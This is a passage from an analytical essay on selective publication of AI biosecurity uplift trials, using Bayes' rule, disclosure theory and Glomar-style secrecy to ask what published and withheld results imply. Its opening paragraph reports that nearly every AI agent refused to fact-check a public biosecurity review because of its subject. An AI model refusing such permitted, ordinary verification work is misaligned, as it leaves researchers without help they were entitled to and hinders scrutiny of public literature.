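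Connecting test scores to real danger also remains a problem. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, announced a newer review of how far biosecurity tests are from measuring real-world risk. Turner tried to use AI agents to check the review's facts and statistics, but nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject, so he finished the checks himself. Such refusals can evidently make the literature harder to check even when its studies are public.

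### Discounting what nobody can check

Alarming results can also lose influence after publication. Suppose two teams run equally good trials and publish their headline results. The team with a null result also publishes its tasks, scores and marking scheme. The team with an alarming result withholds those details because they might help an attacker. A careful reviewer will trust the null result more because outsiders can check it for mistakes.

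A reviewer is right to give less weight to a score published without details of how it was obtained, because it could reflect a poor task, a generous marker or a badly chosen comparison group. But if alarming studies are more likely to omit these details, applying this rule to every study will make the combined evidence too reassuring, even if every headline result was published.

The thirteen controlled trials show how large the effect could be. Counted equally, seven are reassuring and four are alarming, a ratio of 1.75 to 1. Anthropic ran six of the thirteen and published too little about its marking for outsiders to interpret many of the scores. The ratio rises to 2.4 to 1 if a reviewer gives Anthropic's trials half weight, and to 5 to 1 if the reviewer excludes them.

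Anthropic also reported few details of its two trials with reassuring results, so hazard is probably not the only reason details are missing. How much a study discloses seems to depend at least as much on who ran it as on what it found. Giving less weight to thinly reported studies still mainly affects the alarming results, because Anthropic happens to have produced three of those four.

Reviewers do not always apply the discount evenly, either. Peppin and colleagues could not tell whether the "minor uplift" from Claude 3 was significant, yet their caption counted it as non-significant. A consistent reviewer would have counted it as neither. The essay treats Anthropic's 2023 statement more carefully, giving it some weight but less than a published experiment would deserve.

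### What the published trials bear out

Each pressure should leave a different pattern in the record. The table compares those patterns with the thirteen controlled trials, using their original classification.

| Pressure | Expected pattern | Pattern in the trials |
|---|---|---|
| Caution about hazards | Few alarming results | Four of the ten published since 2024 are alarming, so any filter is incomplete |
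| Taste for striking findings | Few null results | Seven are reassuring; not borne out |
| Funders and advocates | Mostly alarming results from biosecurity groups | Esvelt's and Active Site's are reassuring, Zhang and colleagues' is alarming; not borne out |
| Companies seeking an easy release | Developers' own trials more reassuring than others | Four of developers' eight are reassuring, against three of the other five; true of OpenAI and Amazon, but not of Anthropic |
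| Companies showing power or seeking regulation | Developers' own trials more alarming than others | Three of eight are alarming, against one of five; all three are Anthropic's |
| Delay | Reassuring results mostly from older models | At least four of the seven tested models from before 2025; none of the four alarming ones did |
| Discounting | Alarming results harder to check | Three of the four alarming trials are Anthropic's, against two of the seven reassuring ones |

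Delay and discounting fit the evidence best. Both make the published record look more reassuring than it should, without anyone having to hide a result. The pressures towards alarm are easier to see in the uncontrolled studies of 2023, and in how policy papers cited them, than in the controlled trials.

These comparisons are rough. Moving one trial to another category would change several of them, and the table cannot include studies that were never published. Some patterns have more than one explanation. Anthropic may report more uplift because it wants regulation, or because it tests its strongest models more often than its rivals do and gives them to trained biologists.

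The pattern in the row on delay would also appear if newer models helped more. Researchers can check this by testing old and new models on the same task. Anthropic did this in its virology trial, where protocols written with Claude Mythos Preview had fewer critical failures on average than those written with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The groups were small, but the difference suggests that the models have improved, which makes older null results a poor guide to current models.

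## Calculating how far to adjust

A reader who thinks alarming results go unpublished more often than reassuring ones should put less trust in a run of reassuring results. The reader can calculate how much less with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Nobody has good estimates of how often each kind of uplift result gets published, but trying different estimates in the formula shows how much they matter, and some decisions don't depend on them.

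### What a null result is worth

The calculation compares two hypotheses about one generation of models and one task: H, that the models give substantial uplift, and L, that they give little. Each study's result is either reassuring or alarming. Research teams publish a reassuring result with probability *r* and an alarming one with probability *a*. If the suspected skew exists, *a* is smaller than *r*.

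The numbers in the following example are invented. The reader starts with a 50% belief in H. A study has a 0.5 chance of a null result if H is true, because trials often miss real effects, and a 0.95 chance if L is true. Every reassuring result in the example is a null result, and *r* is 0.8, so teams leave one in five null results unpublished.

The weight of a piece of evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable it is under one hypothesis than under the other. For a null result, the ratio of H to L is 0.5 / 0.95, or 0.526, which means that a null is nearly twice as probable if the models give little uplift. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds on H by this ratio for each null. A 50% belief is odds of 1, so after three nulls the odds are

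0.526 × 0.526 × 0.526 = 0.146

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves. Here 0.146 / 1.146 gives 13%. A reader who ignores selective publication would therefore go from 50% to 13% after three published nulls. (Multiplying the ratios assumes that the studies are independent, which trials run by the same contractor may not be.)

Even if teams withhold alarming results, 13% is the right answer when the reader knew about all three studies before any results came out and would have noticed if one had never reported. The chance of seeing a published null from a particular study is then 0.5 × *r* under H and 0.95 × *r* under L. The *r* cancels and *a* doesn't appear, so the ratio is still 0.526.

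RAND's trial comes close to this case for anyone who read its advance announcement. They can give its null result full weight, apart from allowing for the trial's small size. But they also have to account for announced trials whose results were never released, such as Meta's.

### When readers hear only of published studies

Most readers learn that a study exists by reading its results. They should compare how common nulls are *among published studies* under each hypothesis. That share is

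(chance of a null × *r*) / (chance of a null × *r* + chance of an alarming result × *a*)

Suppose *a* is 0.3. Under H, the share of published studies that are null is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15), or 0.727. Under L, it is 0.760 / (0.760 + 0.015), or 0.981. Published nulls are now common under both hypotheses, so each one is weaker evidence for L. The likelihood ratio is 0.727 / 0.981, or 0.742, instead of 0.526. Three nulls bring the odds to 0.408, which is a 29% belief in H.

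If *a* is 0, every published study is a null whether or not the models help, so the ratio is exactly 1. The reader stays at 50% no matter how many nulls are published.

*a* and *r* affect the answer only through their ratio, *a* / *r*, which is the publication rate of alarming results relative to reassuring ones. If teams published half as many results of each kind, with *r* at 0.4 and *a* at 0.15, belief after three nulls would still be 29%. A reader who doesn't know how many studies exist therefore has to estimate only the ratio.

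The calculation also ignores how many studies appeared, which is reasonable for someone with no idea how many were run. A reader who had expected about five to be run, allowing for random variation around that average, would reach almost the same answer, 31%. But a reader who had expected twenty and saw three would reach 93%, because under H more of the twenty would be alarming and so more would go unpublished. That figure deserves little trust, because three published studies out of twenty would be surprising under either hypothesis, and the most likely explanation is that far fewer than twenty were run.

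The correction also makes less difference when trials are less likely to detect an effect, and many real trials are less likely to detect one than those in this example. If the chance of a null under H were 0.8 instead of 0.5, three nulls would lower belief in H only to 37% without any correction, and to 45% with *a* at 0.3.

### Adding a published alarming result

Suppose a fourth study appears and is alarming. Without a correction, its likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.05, or 10, so the odds go from 0.146 to 1.46 and belief rises from 13% to 59%.

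With *a* at 0.3, alarming results make up 27.3% of published studies under H and 1.9% under L. The ratio is about 14, which raises the odds of H from 0.408 to 5.75 and belief in H to 85%. The correction gives the three nulls less weight and the alarming result more, so discounting the nulls is only half the adjustment.

A published alarming result also rules out *a* = 0, because at that value teams would have withheld it. As *a* approaches 0, belief approaches 95%, the level it would reach if the null results were ignored and only the one alarming study counted.

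These high figures depend on the assumption that a study gives a false alarm only one time in twenty. Small trials with loosely defined outcomes might do so more often. If the rate were one in five, the 59% would fall to 38% and the 85% to 62%. Anyone applying the correction to real studies should therefore assess the quality of the alarming trial at least as carefully as they estimate the number of missing ones.

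### When the number of studies is known

Suppose the reader knows from registrations or funding announcements that five studies took place, of which three published null results and two have reported nothing. The three null results now count in full again, which brings the reader's belief to 13%, but the two unreported studies are also evidence.

If *a* is 0, teams publish no alarming results and also leave some nulls unpublished. The chance that a study's result goes unpublished is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8), or 0.60, under H and 1 − (0.95 × 0.8), or 0.24, under L. Each unpublished result therefore multiplies the odds on H by 2.5, and two multiply them by 6.25. The final odds are 0.146 × 6.25, or 0.911, so belief in H is 48%.

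That is close to the 50% for an unknown number of studies, but only by coincidence. If all five studies had reported nulls, belief would be 4% even with *a* at 0, because a policy of withholding alarming results doesn't weaken the evidence when readers can tell that there were none to withhold.

| What the reader sees | *a* = 0.8 (no skew) | *a* = 0.3 | *a* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three published nulls, number of studies unknown | 13% | 29% | 50% |
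| Three published nulls and one published alarming result, number unknown | 59% | 85% | Cannot happen |
| Five known studies: three published nulls, two silent | 13% | 37% | 48% |
| Five known studies: five published nulls | 4% | 4% | 4% |

When the number is known, the overall publication rate matters as well as the relative one. Halving both rates, to 0.4 and 0.15, changes the 37% in the table to 17%. If teams often publish nothing, a team's silence is only weak evidence of an alarming result. The calculation also leaves out the many other reasons an institution may have for saying nothing.

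The economics paper *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) makes the same distinction. It calls the data *truncated* when unpublished studies are invisible to readers, and *censored* when readers know the studies exist but not their results. It mentions pre-registration of experiments as a source of censored data. Its formula for truncated data extends the one above from two possible results to a continuous range. The formula multiplies the probability of each result by the chance of publishing it, then divides by the average chance of publication given the true effect.

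### One shared question or many separate ones

According to a well-known argument, a Bayesian reader should not correct for selection at all. Senn (2008) discusses a version that the statistician Dawid put forward in 1994. Dawid reasoned that a Bayesian conclusion already takes account of all the data, so it should be the same whether somebody chose the question before or after seeing the results.

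Andrews and Kasy show in a supplement to their paper that whether this applies to published studies depends on what the studies have in common. At one extreme, every study measures a different quantity and the reader already knows how those quantities are distributed, so the results need no correction. At the other extreme, every study measures the same quantity, and the results need the full correction.

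Suppose, in the example, that each study tests an unrelated model and that half of all such models give substantial uplift. A null for one model then lowers the belief that this model gives substantial uplift from 50% to 34%, whatever the value of *a*, because any alarming results that teams withheld about other models are not evidence about this one. If all the studies test the same model on the same task, the withheld results are evidence about that model. Belief after one null is then 43% with *a* at 0.3, and 50% with *a* at 0.

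Real uplift studies fall somewhere between these extremes. Models of the same generation have similar abilities, so an unpublished trial of one is evidence about the others. An unpublished laboratory trial is weaker evidence about how well people write plans. An estimate for a particular model in a particular trial therefore needs less correction than a general estimate of whether "AI" helps people make weapons. Because H concerns one generation and one task, the full correction is the natural starting point.

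### Why the usual statistical tools don't help

Researchers in many fields try to estimate publication bias from the published results. The oldest tool is the *funnel plot*, a graph of each study's estimated effect against its precision. Small studies scatter widely and large ones cluster near the true effect, so a complete literature should look like a symmetrical funnel. If teams hold back small studies with null results, one side of the wide end will be missing.

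The suspected skew in uplift studies should leave the opposite gap, with small alarming studies missing. The thirteen controlled trials don't show that gap, since three of the four alarming ones were small and the two largest trials were reassuring. A funnel plot would suggest that small *reassuring* trials are missing and that the record exaggerates uplift. But the pattern could easily come from differences in participants, tasks and models, and a funnel plot cannot separate the effects of those differences from selective publication.

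Formal tests of a funnel's symmetry have the same weakness and others. *The SNP rs931794 in 15q25.1 Is Associated with Lung Cancer Risk*, a genetics paper that had only five studies, notes that the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical trials, advises against using these tests with fewer than ten. Thirteen trials just pass that minimum. But *Publication and related bias in meta-analysis* found that one common version of the test gave too many false positives when trials were all of similar size or had few events, and Active Site's main outcome had nine events in total.

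*Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (Schimmack, 2026) describes two other kinds of test, which look for signs of selection around the threshold for statistical significance. One checks whether a literature contains more significant results than the statistical power of its studies would predict. The other checks for an excess of *p*-values just below 0.05 and a gap just above it. For uplift studies, both tests would have to look for the reverse, either too few significant results or a gap just below 0.05. Thirteen trials with different outcomes provide far too few *p*-values to do this.

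*Selection models* jointly estimate how the true effects vary between studies and how much more often one kind of result gets published than another. Andrews and Kasy give two ways to do this.

Andrews and Kasy's first method uses systematic replications. If results did not affect which original studies were published, an original estimate should exceed its replication about as often as the replication exceeds the original, after adjusting for differences in sample size. An imbalance indicates selective publication. Applying this method to 18 economics experiments, they estimated that significant results were more than thirty times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. The uplift literature has no comparable set of replications.

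The second method needs only the published studies. It compares imprecise studies with precise ones and assumes that both measure effects drawn from the same range. Without selection, the imprecise results should then look like a noisier version of the precise ones. The assumption of a shared range fails for the uplift trials because the small and large trials tested different people on different tasks.

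Andrews and Kasy's last application shows that selection can be hard to estimate from a small literature, even when the studies are much more alike than the uplift trials. They took 22 estimates, from 20 trials, of how mass treatment for intestinal worms affects children's weight. Their model suggested that null results were about 2.5 times as likely to be included as significant ones, which is the direction suspected for uplift studies. But the standard error was 1.9, so the data were also compatible with no selection, or with selection in favor of significant results, and Andrews and Kasy drew no firm conclusion. The uplift trials are fewer and measure more varied outcomes, from virus protocols to pipetting.

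More studies might not solve the problem. Schimmack reviews earlier simulations and concludes that detecting bias with fewer than 100 studies is practically impossible. In his own simulations, tests had low power even with 1,000 studies if the true effects varied and the data did not fit the model's assumptions. The usual selection models also gave confidence intervals that were too narrow and contained the true amount of bias only about half the time. He recommends z-curve, whose intervals were reliable in his simulations, but he tested it on large literatures in which the missing results were the statistically insignificant ones.

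A test that finds no significant bias in the uplift literature would therefore be a null result from a study with almost no power.

### Asking how strong the selection would have to be

If the amount of selection can't be estimated, a reader can still try different amounts and see how the results change. Statisticians call this *sensitivity analysis*. *Meta-analysis, funnel plots and sensitivity analysis* (2000) recommended it because any correction for publication bias rests on assumptions that the data cannot test. *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models* (2025) adds that sensitivity analysis works with a handful of studies, whereas most methods that estimate the selection need large samples.

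Mathur and VanderWeele (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis for publication bias in meta‐analyses*, ask how many times more likely publication would have to be for one kind of result than for another before the conclusion changed. The conclusion is fairly safe if the answer is thirty, but not if it is two.

The same question applies to the three published nulls. Suppose an official would act if the probability of substantial uplift were above 25%. Without a correction for selective publication, the probability is 13%, so the official would not act. It passes 25% once reassuring results are about 2.1 times as likely to be published as alarming ones. That is a modest degree of selection, so three nulls of this quality would give the official little reassurance.

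Mathur and VanderWeele also have a simple rule for the worst case. If publication favours significant results by an unknown and possibly enormous amount, the most pessimistic estimate is the average of only the studies that publication disfavours. For uplift, the suspected filter works the other way, so that would mean averaging only the alarming trials. This is the continuous version of the 95% in the example, where the null results had lost all their weight. The limit is useful when even the disfavoured studies point the same way as the rest. Here the disfavoured trials are alarming by definition, so the worst case is bound to be alarming too, and the reader has to decide how extreme a filter is believable.

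### What a complete register made possible

Researchers could find out which antidepressant trials had taken place, including unpublished ones, from the files of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). American drug companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use to support an application to sell a drug. They must also specify their methods beforehand and report the results afterwards.

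Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared those files with the medical journals. (This is the psychiatrist Erick Turner, not the Turner who wrote on biosecurity benchmarks in 2026.) They found 74 trials of 12 drugs, with 12,564 patients.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
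|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

The journals published 51 trials, of which 48, or 94%, appeared positive. The FDA judged 51% of all the trials to be positive. The average effect was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the journals exaggerated it by about a third. Correcting for the bias made the estimated effect smaller, but the drugs still worked better than placebo.

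In the eleven negative or questionable trials that journals presented as positive, the result that the company had specified in advance was not significant, and the article either left it out or gave more prominence to something else. A list of missing papers would not have revealed this. Turner and colleagues could see it only because the FDA had a record of what each trial was meant to measure.

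The usual tools for detecting publication bias would have missed nearly all of it. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* drew funnel plots of the published trials for each of the 12 drugs and found no sign that small trials gave better results, although 23 of the 74 trials were missing. One likely reason is that the unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones (medians of 146 and 153 patients), so their absence left no gap at the wide end of the funnel, where small trials appear.

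The register also lets us measure how much less likely disfavoured results are to be published, which uplift researchers have to guess. Journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials (97%) and 14 of the 36 others (39%) in some form. The disfavoured results were therefore about 0.4 times as likely to appear as the favoured ones. The example used nearly the same ratio, with *a* / *r* equal to 0.3 / 0.8, or 0.375. If alarming uplift results went unpublished at the same rate as disfavoured antidepressant results, belief in H after three published nulls would be 28%.

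If teams also presented alarming results as reassuring, as often as companies presented negative trials as positive, the reader's belief after three apparent nulls would be 46%, barely lower than before seeing any studies. Nobody has shown that uplift researchers do this, but when a trial measures many outcomes, they have a similar choice of which to emphasise.

The antidepressant ratio shows how strong a publication filter can be when companies have money at stake, which makes a value near 0.4 plausible. It does not measure the filter created by caution about information hazards, which could be weaker or stronger.

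The figure can also change over time. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive, and 7 of the 15 negative trials appeared as negative, compared with roughly one in ten negative trials of the older drugs. Journals exaggerated the average effect by 0.05, down from 0.10. Between the two sets of trials, journals and American law had begun to require registration, though the researchers could not be sure that this caused the change. A ratio measured in one period may be wrong for the next, and publication practices for uplift studies are only a few years old.

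### A procedure for readers and officials

Without a register, the best a reader can do is to work through a range of assumptions in a fixed order.

1. Fix the question. Choose a generation of models, a group of people, a task and the amount of help that counts as substantial. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives an example. His threshold has two parts. In a randomised trial, AI must enable an extra 10 in every 100 science and engineering graduates to make a virus of a specified complexity, and AI must also help people write attack plans that an expert panel like RAND's would judge satisfactory.
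2. Sort the studies. Give full weight to results from studies that the reader would have known about anyway, and include any of those that have stayed silent. Use the corrected ratio for studies known only from their results.
3. Set ranges for *a* and *r* before calculating anything. If the number of studies is unknown, a range for *a* / *r* is enough. A value of 1 means no skew, 0.4 matches the older antidepressants, and 0 is possible only if no alarming result on the question has appeared. Set ranges for the chance of a null under each hypothesis too, since these can matter as much.
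4. Report the range of answers, together with the starting belief. A single corrected figure would hide the fact that somebody chose the values of *a* and *r*.
5. Compare the range with the decision. If the decision is the same throughout, stop.

In the example with three published nulls, the probability ranges from 13% to 50%. An official who would pay for extra safeguards at any probability above 10% should therefore pay for them, however many alarming studies are missing. For an official whose threshold is 25%, the decision depends on how likely an alarming result is to be published compared with a reassuring one, and it changes at a ratio of about 0.48 (the reciprocal of 2.1). That official can ask the people who run and review such trials whether an alarming result is at least half as likely to be published as a reassuring one.

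The range may also be small compared with other uncertainties. Righetti estimates that crossing his threshold would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, if nobody took further precautions. If H meant crossing that threshold, a belief of 13% would imply a yearly chance of about 0.26%, and a belief of 50% about 0.58%. The whole dispute over selective publication would then change the estimate by a factor of a little over two. Righetti's 90% range for the risk after the threshold is crossed runs from 0.15% to 13%, a factor of more than eighty. An official working from those figures could find better evidence about how many people would attempt an attack, and how many would succeed, more useful than a better estimate of *a*.

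## Drawing conclusions from silence

Suppose a team announces an uplift study, and two years later nobody outside the team has seen a result. Under Bayes' rule, the missing result is evidence about what the study found if teams publish one kind of result more readily than another. The strength of that evidence depends largely on whether the team has a result at all and what else could have delayed it. Economists studied a similar problem in the 1980s, in which sellers know more about their goods than buyers do.

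### Why a silent seller looks guilty

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside. He may say nothing, but he cannot lie about the number, because the buyer can check it later. A buyer who hears nothing should assume that the box is empty, because if it held three apples, the seller could have said "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a buyer who is told "at least six" should assume that there are exactly six. The seller knows that buyers think this way, so he states the true number.

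In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion about a salesman who chooses which facts to show a customer. The customer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that the salesman withholds a fact only if it is very unfavourable. The salesman then does best by disclosing everything. In a variant, the customer can take in only a few facts, so the salesman shows the best ones and the customer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. If a system card reports four evaluations out of an unknown number, a reader could likewise assume that the unreported results are no better than the worst of the four.

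The same reasoning applies to an AI company that wants to release a model and has measured its uplift. If the company found none, it will publish. Readers then know that a silent company found at least some, so a company that found only a little will also publish, so that readers don't assume it found more. This continues until only the company with the highest uplift has nothing to gain by publishing.

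The argument from silence works only if readers know that the company has a result and could easily prove it. Milgrom points out that the customer in his example can in effect check the salesman's claim "I have reported everything I know", and he leaves aside the case where nobody can tell how much the salesman knows. Readers of uplift studies usually can't tell how much the company knows.

Drawing conclusions from silence also requires the audience to agree on which results are good. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) summarises research on why firms stay quiet when they are unsure what their audience wants. AI companies have this problem because a result that worries a regulator may impress a customer who wants a capable laboratory assistant.

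Readers may also be less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which one player could reveal or conceal information and another had to guess it. The informed players revealed favourable information and hid unfavourable information, as expected. Many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. People who follow uplift research seldom get such feedback, because withheld results rarely come out later.

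### When there may be nothing to report

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers sometimes withhold forecasts that would move their company's share price. One of his answers is that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has no forecast or is hiding a bad one. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent, while those with good news still publish it.

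A simple example shows how much a company can hide when readers don't know whether it has a result. Suppose an uplift score can fall anywhere from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and the company wants readers to believe its score is low. Readers think there is an even chance that the company has a score. The company then does best by publishing any score below about 59 and hiding any score above that. If the company publishes nothing, readers will estimate about 59. There is about a 71% chance that it has no score, in which case their best guess is still 50, and a 29% chance that it is hiding a score, in which case their best guess is 79.

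So a company with a score of 95 can stay silent, and a careful reader will raise their estimate only from 50 to 59. If readers are 90% sure that the company has a score, silence raises their estimate to 76. If they are 99% sure, it rises to 91. Evidence that a trial finished is therefore worth looking for, even if it doesn't reveal the outcome.

### When the motive is public safety

These models assume that whoever stays silent is protecting a sale or a share price. A team may instead withhold a result for fear of helping attackers, but its motive affects the inference less than one might expect, because the calculation uses only how often each kind of result is published. If conscientious teams and embarrassed companies withhold alarming results equally often, silence from either is equally strong evidence of an alarming result.

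If attackers take silence as proof that a model is very useful, a team that found only slight uplift still has some reason to publish, because the result can discourage them. But publication may carry its own risks, such as drawing attention to the subject, so a cautious team might also withhold a moderate result. Its silence therefore suggests a result that worried its reviewers, but not necessarily the worst possible one.

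A team's reason for staying silent affects whether suspicion can get it to disclose its results. In Grossman's market, suspicious buyers get the truth because a seller who stays silent loses money. Suspicious readers may get nothing from a team that thinks publication would endanger people, and if the team is right, pushing it to publish would be a mistake. The team can also brief officials privately, so public silence doesn't show that the government is uninformed.

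A safety-minded team can also withhold good news, which no salesman would want to do, so that readers can infer less from its silence.

### Withholding only alarming results gives them away

If an institution publishes every reassuring result and withholds every alarming one, anyone who knows that a study finished and sees no report can work out that the result was alarming. The methods and the size of the effect stay secret, but knowing that AI helped may be enough to encourage an attacker. The policy hides an alarming result only if outsiders don't know about the study.

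The institution also has to withhold some reassuring null results to hide whether an unpublished result was alarming. The table assumes that readers initially give a study a 20% chance of an alarming result, that every result is either alarming or null, and that the institution never publishes an alarming one.

| Chance that a null result is published | Chance that a silent study was alarming | Null results lost, out of ten |
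|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 80% | 56% | 2 |
| 50% | 33% | 5 |
| 20% | 24% | 8 |
| 0% | 20% | 10 |

Only the policy in the last row, publishing nothing, completely hides which way the results point. If an institution never publishes alarming results but publishes some nulls, its silence becomes somewhat more alarming. This is because a reader's possible later beliefs must average out to the belief they held before the outcome was known. For example, if a published null would lower the reader's estimated chance of an alarming result from 20% to zero, silence must raise it above 20%.

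Governments could have used the withheld null results to direct money towards more serious threats. The institution would also have to randomly choose which null results to withhold, from studies much like the one it wants to hide. If it withheld only small, dull trials, its silence about a large one would still reveal the result. It could hide the result of a laboratory trial with 153 participants only by also withholding null results from other trials of that size, and there are hardly any.

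Readers can also infer less from silence if the institution publishes some alarming results. If it published 80% of both alarming and null results, a reader who saw no report would still put the chance that the result was alarming at 20%, and the public would lose only two in ten null results. The drawback is that most alarming results would be public.

### "Neither confirm nor deny"

Governments face the same problem when somebody asks for a secret document. In the United States, an agency normally searches for the record, removes whatever the law protects and states which exemption it used. OGIS (2024), the federal office that helps people with freedom of information requests, explains that this confirms the record exists. When even that is secret, the agency "neither confirms nor denies" that the record exists. Americans call this a Glomar response, after the Glomar Explorer, a submarine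 retrieval ship that the CIA refused to confirm or deny anything about in the 1970s.

Refusing to confirm or deny that records exist works only if agencies also do it when they have no records. The Department of Justice's *Privacy "Glomarization"* (1986) describes a hypothetical agency that receives ten requests for investigation files on named people and answers the first nine by saying that it has no records. If it then refuses to confirm or deny that it has a file on the tenth person, it reveals that the file exists. An AI company that publishes nine reassuring trials and declines to discuss the tenth is in the same position. Anthropic's silence about a trial would reveal less about whether the result was alarming, because the company has published alarming results before.

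The same reasoning applies in British law. The information regulator, the ICO, tells public bodies to use the "neither confirm nor deny" response consistently and allows them to use it even when they hold no relevant information. It quotes a tribunal's remark that otherwise "there would be little point in it". In one case, the Ministry of Defence refused to say whether it held a list of certain advanced weapons. The tribunal agreed that either answer would help an enemy, who would learn either what to prepare for or that no preparation was needed.

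Uplift results differ from the weapons list in that the only reason to withhold a null result is to stop people from inferring an alarming one from silence. Withholding null results would therefore deprive the public of harmless information.

Partial answers can also reveal a pattern. In a July 2025 surveillance case, summarised by the Department of Justice, an American appeals court accepted that piecemeal disclosures could show targets which means of communication were still secure. Similarly, if a company published uplift trials for chemical and cyber weapons but stopped publishing them for biological weapons, readers would notice which subject was missing.

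In a few law enforcement cases, even refusing to confirm or deny that records exist reveals too much. The Department of Justice guide to the Freedom of Information Act describes exclusions for these cases, which let an agency treat the records as if the Act did not cover them. The equivalent for a research team would be to keep the whole study secret, which is realistic only for small trials inside companies.

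This kind of secrecy can become routine. The Reporters Committee, an American press freedom organisation, counted more than 2,700 such responses from the National Security Agency alone over five fiscal years. Nobody outside the agency can tell from the responses how many concealed a real record.

### What 77 forecasters might have made of silence

A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute can help estimate what it would mean if a study's results went unpublished. In 2025 the institute asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome of Active Site's laboratory trial. Their median forecasts for success on the core tasks were 27% with AI and 12% with only the internet, and both were too high.

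The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's result, and the median fell to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it.

The institute then asked them to imagine that somebody repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, and that 25% of the AI group succeeded compared with 5% of the internet-only group. In this scenario, their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.7%.

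The survey did not ask what the forecasters would conclude if the trial never reported, but their answers allow a rough estimate. As an illustration, suppose that they had given an alarming result a 20% chance, that Active Site would never have published one, and that it would have published a null 80% of the time. The chance of silence is then

0.20 + (0.80 × 0.20) = 0.36

More than half of that comes from the alarming result, so the chance of alarm given silence is 0.20 / 0.36, or 56%. If an alarming result means an outbreak risk of 0.7% and a null means 0.2%, silence implies

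(0.56 × 0.7%) + (0.44 × 0.2%) = 0.48%

Silence would therefore have raised the forecast from 0.3% to about 0.48%, while the published null result lowered it to 0.2%. The starting 0.3% is the weighted average of a 20% chance of 0.7% and an 80% chance of 0.2%.

The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. A 20% chance is probably too high for an alarming result as large as the hypothetical one. After seeing the 2025 results, the median forecaster expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat. If the chance of an alarming result were 5%, the starting risk would be about 0.23%, and silence would raise it only to 0.30%.

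The 0.2% and 0.7% are also uncertain. When the forecasters imagined a repeat in which only 5% of participants succeeded, their median risk was 0.3%, not 0.2%. Using 0.3% for a null gives a starting risk of 0.38% and a risk after silence of 0.52%. In a different survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a comparable epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained several hypothetical abilities. If 1.5% replaced 0.7%, with a null still at 0.2%, the estimated risk would double after silence, from 0.46% to 0.92%.

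Hong and colleagues took about six months to publish, so silence in the first few weeks would have been weak evidence. If only one null result in ten would have appeared by a given date, silence up to that date raises the 0.3% to just 0.31%. The 80% should therefore be the chance that a null result would have appeared by now, which starts close to zero and grows as the months pass.

### Innocent causes of silence and how to check them

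A laboratory study at Los Alamos shows how easily a reader could mistake a delay in publication for suppression. In July, OpenAI (2024) announced an "upcoming evaluation" with the laboratory to see how well GPT-4o, using voice and vision, could help experts and novices with biology experiments. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which appears to be the pilot from this partnership, is dated 15 December 2025, about 17 months later. Anyone who had concluded after a year of silence that the result was alarming would have been wrong, because the pilot was too small to show much either way.

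The paper suggests ordinary reasons for the wait. The researchers write that such studies can take months to plan and run. They also had to change the model. In early sessions, volunteers found the voice and video version distracting and kept getting instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The final study used ChatGPT o1, mostly through text. The paper does not include the comparison with experts that was part of the announced plan.

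Most innocent explanations leave records, or at least predict an answer to a question that the team can safely be asked.

| Cause | How to check | What would make it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Compare the time since the last session with that of similar studies | The same team published reassuring results much faster |
| Failed study | Look for changes in the registration; ask how many people enrolled and finished | Enrolment was full and most participants finished |
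| Lost funding | Look up the grant or project number; ask the funder whether it paid in full | The funder paid for the whole study |
| Legal or security review | Ask when the review began and whether every study goes through one | Only some studies do, or the review began after the team saw the results |

Los Alamos made some of these checks possible by publishing its ethics approval and funding project numbers. Active Site reported the changes it made after registering its trial. One was an easier pass mark for the virus task, which the team adopted after the study but before learning which group had done better.

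Questions about a study's enrolment or funding work well because an honest team can give the same answer whatever it found. "Was the result alarming?" is a poor question because, if a team says no when that is true and otherwise declines to comment, its refusal reveals that the result was alarming.

The answers can change the estimate considerably. If the study stopped before producing any data, for reasons unrelated to what it would have found, the forecast in the example goes back to 0.3%. If the checks rule out most innocent causes of silence, so that a null result would have been published 95% of the time, the forecast rises to 0.62%.

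Meta's silence about the results of its Llama 4 trial is only weak evidence that they were alarming, because Meta has published so little about its biological testing that it might well have left a null result unreported too. If the prior chance of an alarming result was 20% and the chance that Meta would publish a null result was only 30%, its silence raises the chance of an alarming result to 26%, even assuming Meta would never publish one.

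## Setting rules so that results appear either way

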